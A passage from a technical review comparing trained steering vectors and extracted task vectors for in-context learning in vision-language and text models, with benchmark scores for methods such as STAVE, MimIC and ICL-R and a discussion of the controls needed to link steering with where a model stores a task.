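Two studies tested the base version of Idefics2 on OK-VQA, with these results in percent:

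| Method | Ding and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 29.5 | 43.1 |
| Eight demonstrations | 57.4 | 57.7 |
| MimIC | 59.7 | 58.7 |
| STAVE | 61.0 | – |
| ICL-R | – | 62.5 |

Without demonstrations, the same model scored almost 14 points higher in one study than in the other, so the score depends heavily on details of the test. Nobody appears to have compared STAVE and ICL-R directly, and the 1.5-point difference between their scores is too small to rank them. Ding and colleagues chose the best training epoch for each method by its score on the evaluation data, which makes the scores in their column slightly too high.

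For newer models, the epoch was chosen on separate data. STAVE raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy from 47.4% with four demonstrations to 58.9% on OK-VQA, and from 56.5% to 68.4% on VizWiz. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MimIC scored higher than STAVE on VizWiz (73.4% against 71.3%) and slightly lower on OK-VQA (64.6% against 64.9%).

#### What the vectors change

Most of the improvement seems to come from getting the model to produce answers it could already find. On VQAv2, LLaVA-Interleave without the vectors began 99.1% of its replies with a formatting marker instead of an answer. Idefics2 often already ranked the right first word highest among the possible answers but almost never produced it. The vector on the answer tokens made the model answer, and the vector on the other tokens improved the choice of answer.

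The vectors worked almost as well when the researchers trained them only on prompts without demonstrations. Idefics2 scored 73.3% on VQAv2 with these vectors, compared with 73.5% for the full method. Vectors trained this way can't have stored anything from demonstrations.

The vectors enter before any layer of the language model has run. In an ordinary prompt, the embedding of the word "Answer" is the same whether the demonstrations are about colours or flavours, so it can't contain the task. A vector added there still makes the model do the task. So steering can work very well at a site where the model doesn't store what it inferred.

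Ding and colleagues also trained the same two vectors for later layers of Idefics2 and Qwen-VL. Adding them at the input worked best or tied for best in all four comparisons, and the benefit shrank with depth. A vector added early can influence every later layer, while one added after the last layer can change only the first token of the answer. This explains the pattern better than the idea that the task is located at the very start of the model.

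### Steering from a site and storing a task there

The curve that Hendel, Geva and Globerson found in text models, which peaks in the middle layers, has a different meaning because they copied states from the model without changing them. A copied state can set the task only if the model had already put the task there, whereas training can write a task into any site that influences the answer. Luo and colleagues also copied their vectors, while Fu and colleagues trained theirs.

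*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) makes this contrast in text models. Its method trains a vector from the correct answers, at a chosen layer and token, instead of taking one from the model's activations. Ding and colleagues compared the two approaches in five language models on the 18 text tasks from Hendel and colleagues. Copied hidden states averaged 75.8% and function vectors 48.2%. Fifteen demonstrations in the prompt gave 90.8%, and STAVE, trained on up to 256 examples per task, gave 91.5%. The extracted vectors' lower scores are more informative about the model because they measure how much of the task researchers could recover from those particular sites, while STAVE's score measures how well training can control the model from outside.

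A trained vector can still specify a real rule. One text task asks for the first item of a list and another asks for the last, and both use the same 200 test prompts. With the vectors for each task, every model answered both tasks correctly on all 200 prompts, while the unmodified models did so on at most 2.5%. Only the vectors differed between the two runs, so they must have determined which item the model gave.

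Three controls would help to connect steering with storage. Inserting the same content at random sites tests whether the chosen sites matter. Inserting content from another task tests whether the content carries the rule or only a general push towards answering. Removing the chosen sites' task information while the demonstrations are in the prompt tests whether the model normally relies on them. The main experiments of the five studies cover these as follows:

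| Study | Random sites | Content from another task | Removal with demonstrations present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hojel and colleagues | Yes | Partly, with shared sites for all tasks | No |
| Huang and colleagues | No | Partly, with a quarter of the demonstrations swapped | No |
| Ma and colleagues | No | Partly, with some demonstrations from another dataset | No |
| Qiu and colleagues | No | No, but a comparison without demonstrations | No |
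| Ding and colleagues | Random groups of tokens | Yes, in text models | No |

For the random groups in the last row, Ding and colleagues kept the number of tokens per vector but assigned tokens to the two vectors at random. They tested these groups with small updates before any training. In LLaVA-Interleave, separating the answer tokens from the rest reduced the loss 3.4 to 7.5 times as much as a single shared vector did, while the reduction from random groups was within about 5% of the shared vector's. This shows that the answer tokens are especially good places to steer from, but it isn't evidence about storage at the input.

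The most important missing control is to remove the outputs of the heads that Huang and colleagues or Ma and colleagues selected. Researchers could replace them with outputs from a prompt that has the same pictures but demonstrates another task, as in the swap between the colour and flavour prompts. They could do the same to an equal number of random heads in the same layers for comparison.

The choice of benchmark also matters. In Huang and colleagues' tests, four demonstrations lowered Idefics2's OK-VQA score from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a removal experiment would have had no benefit to remove.
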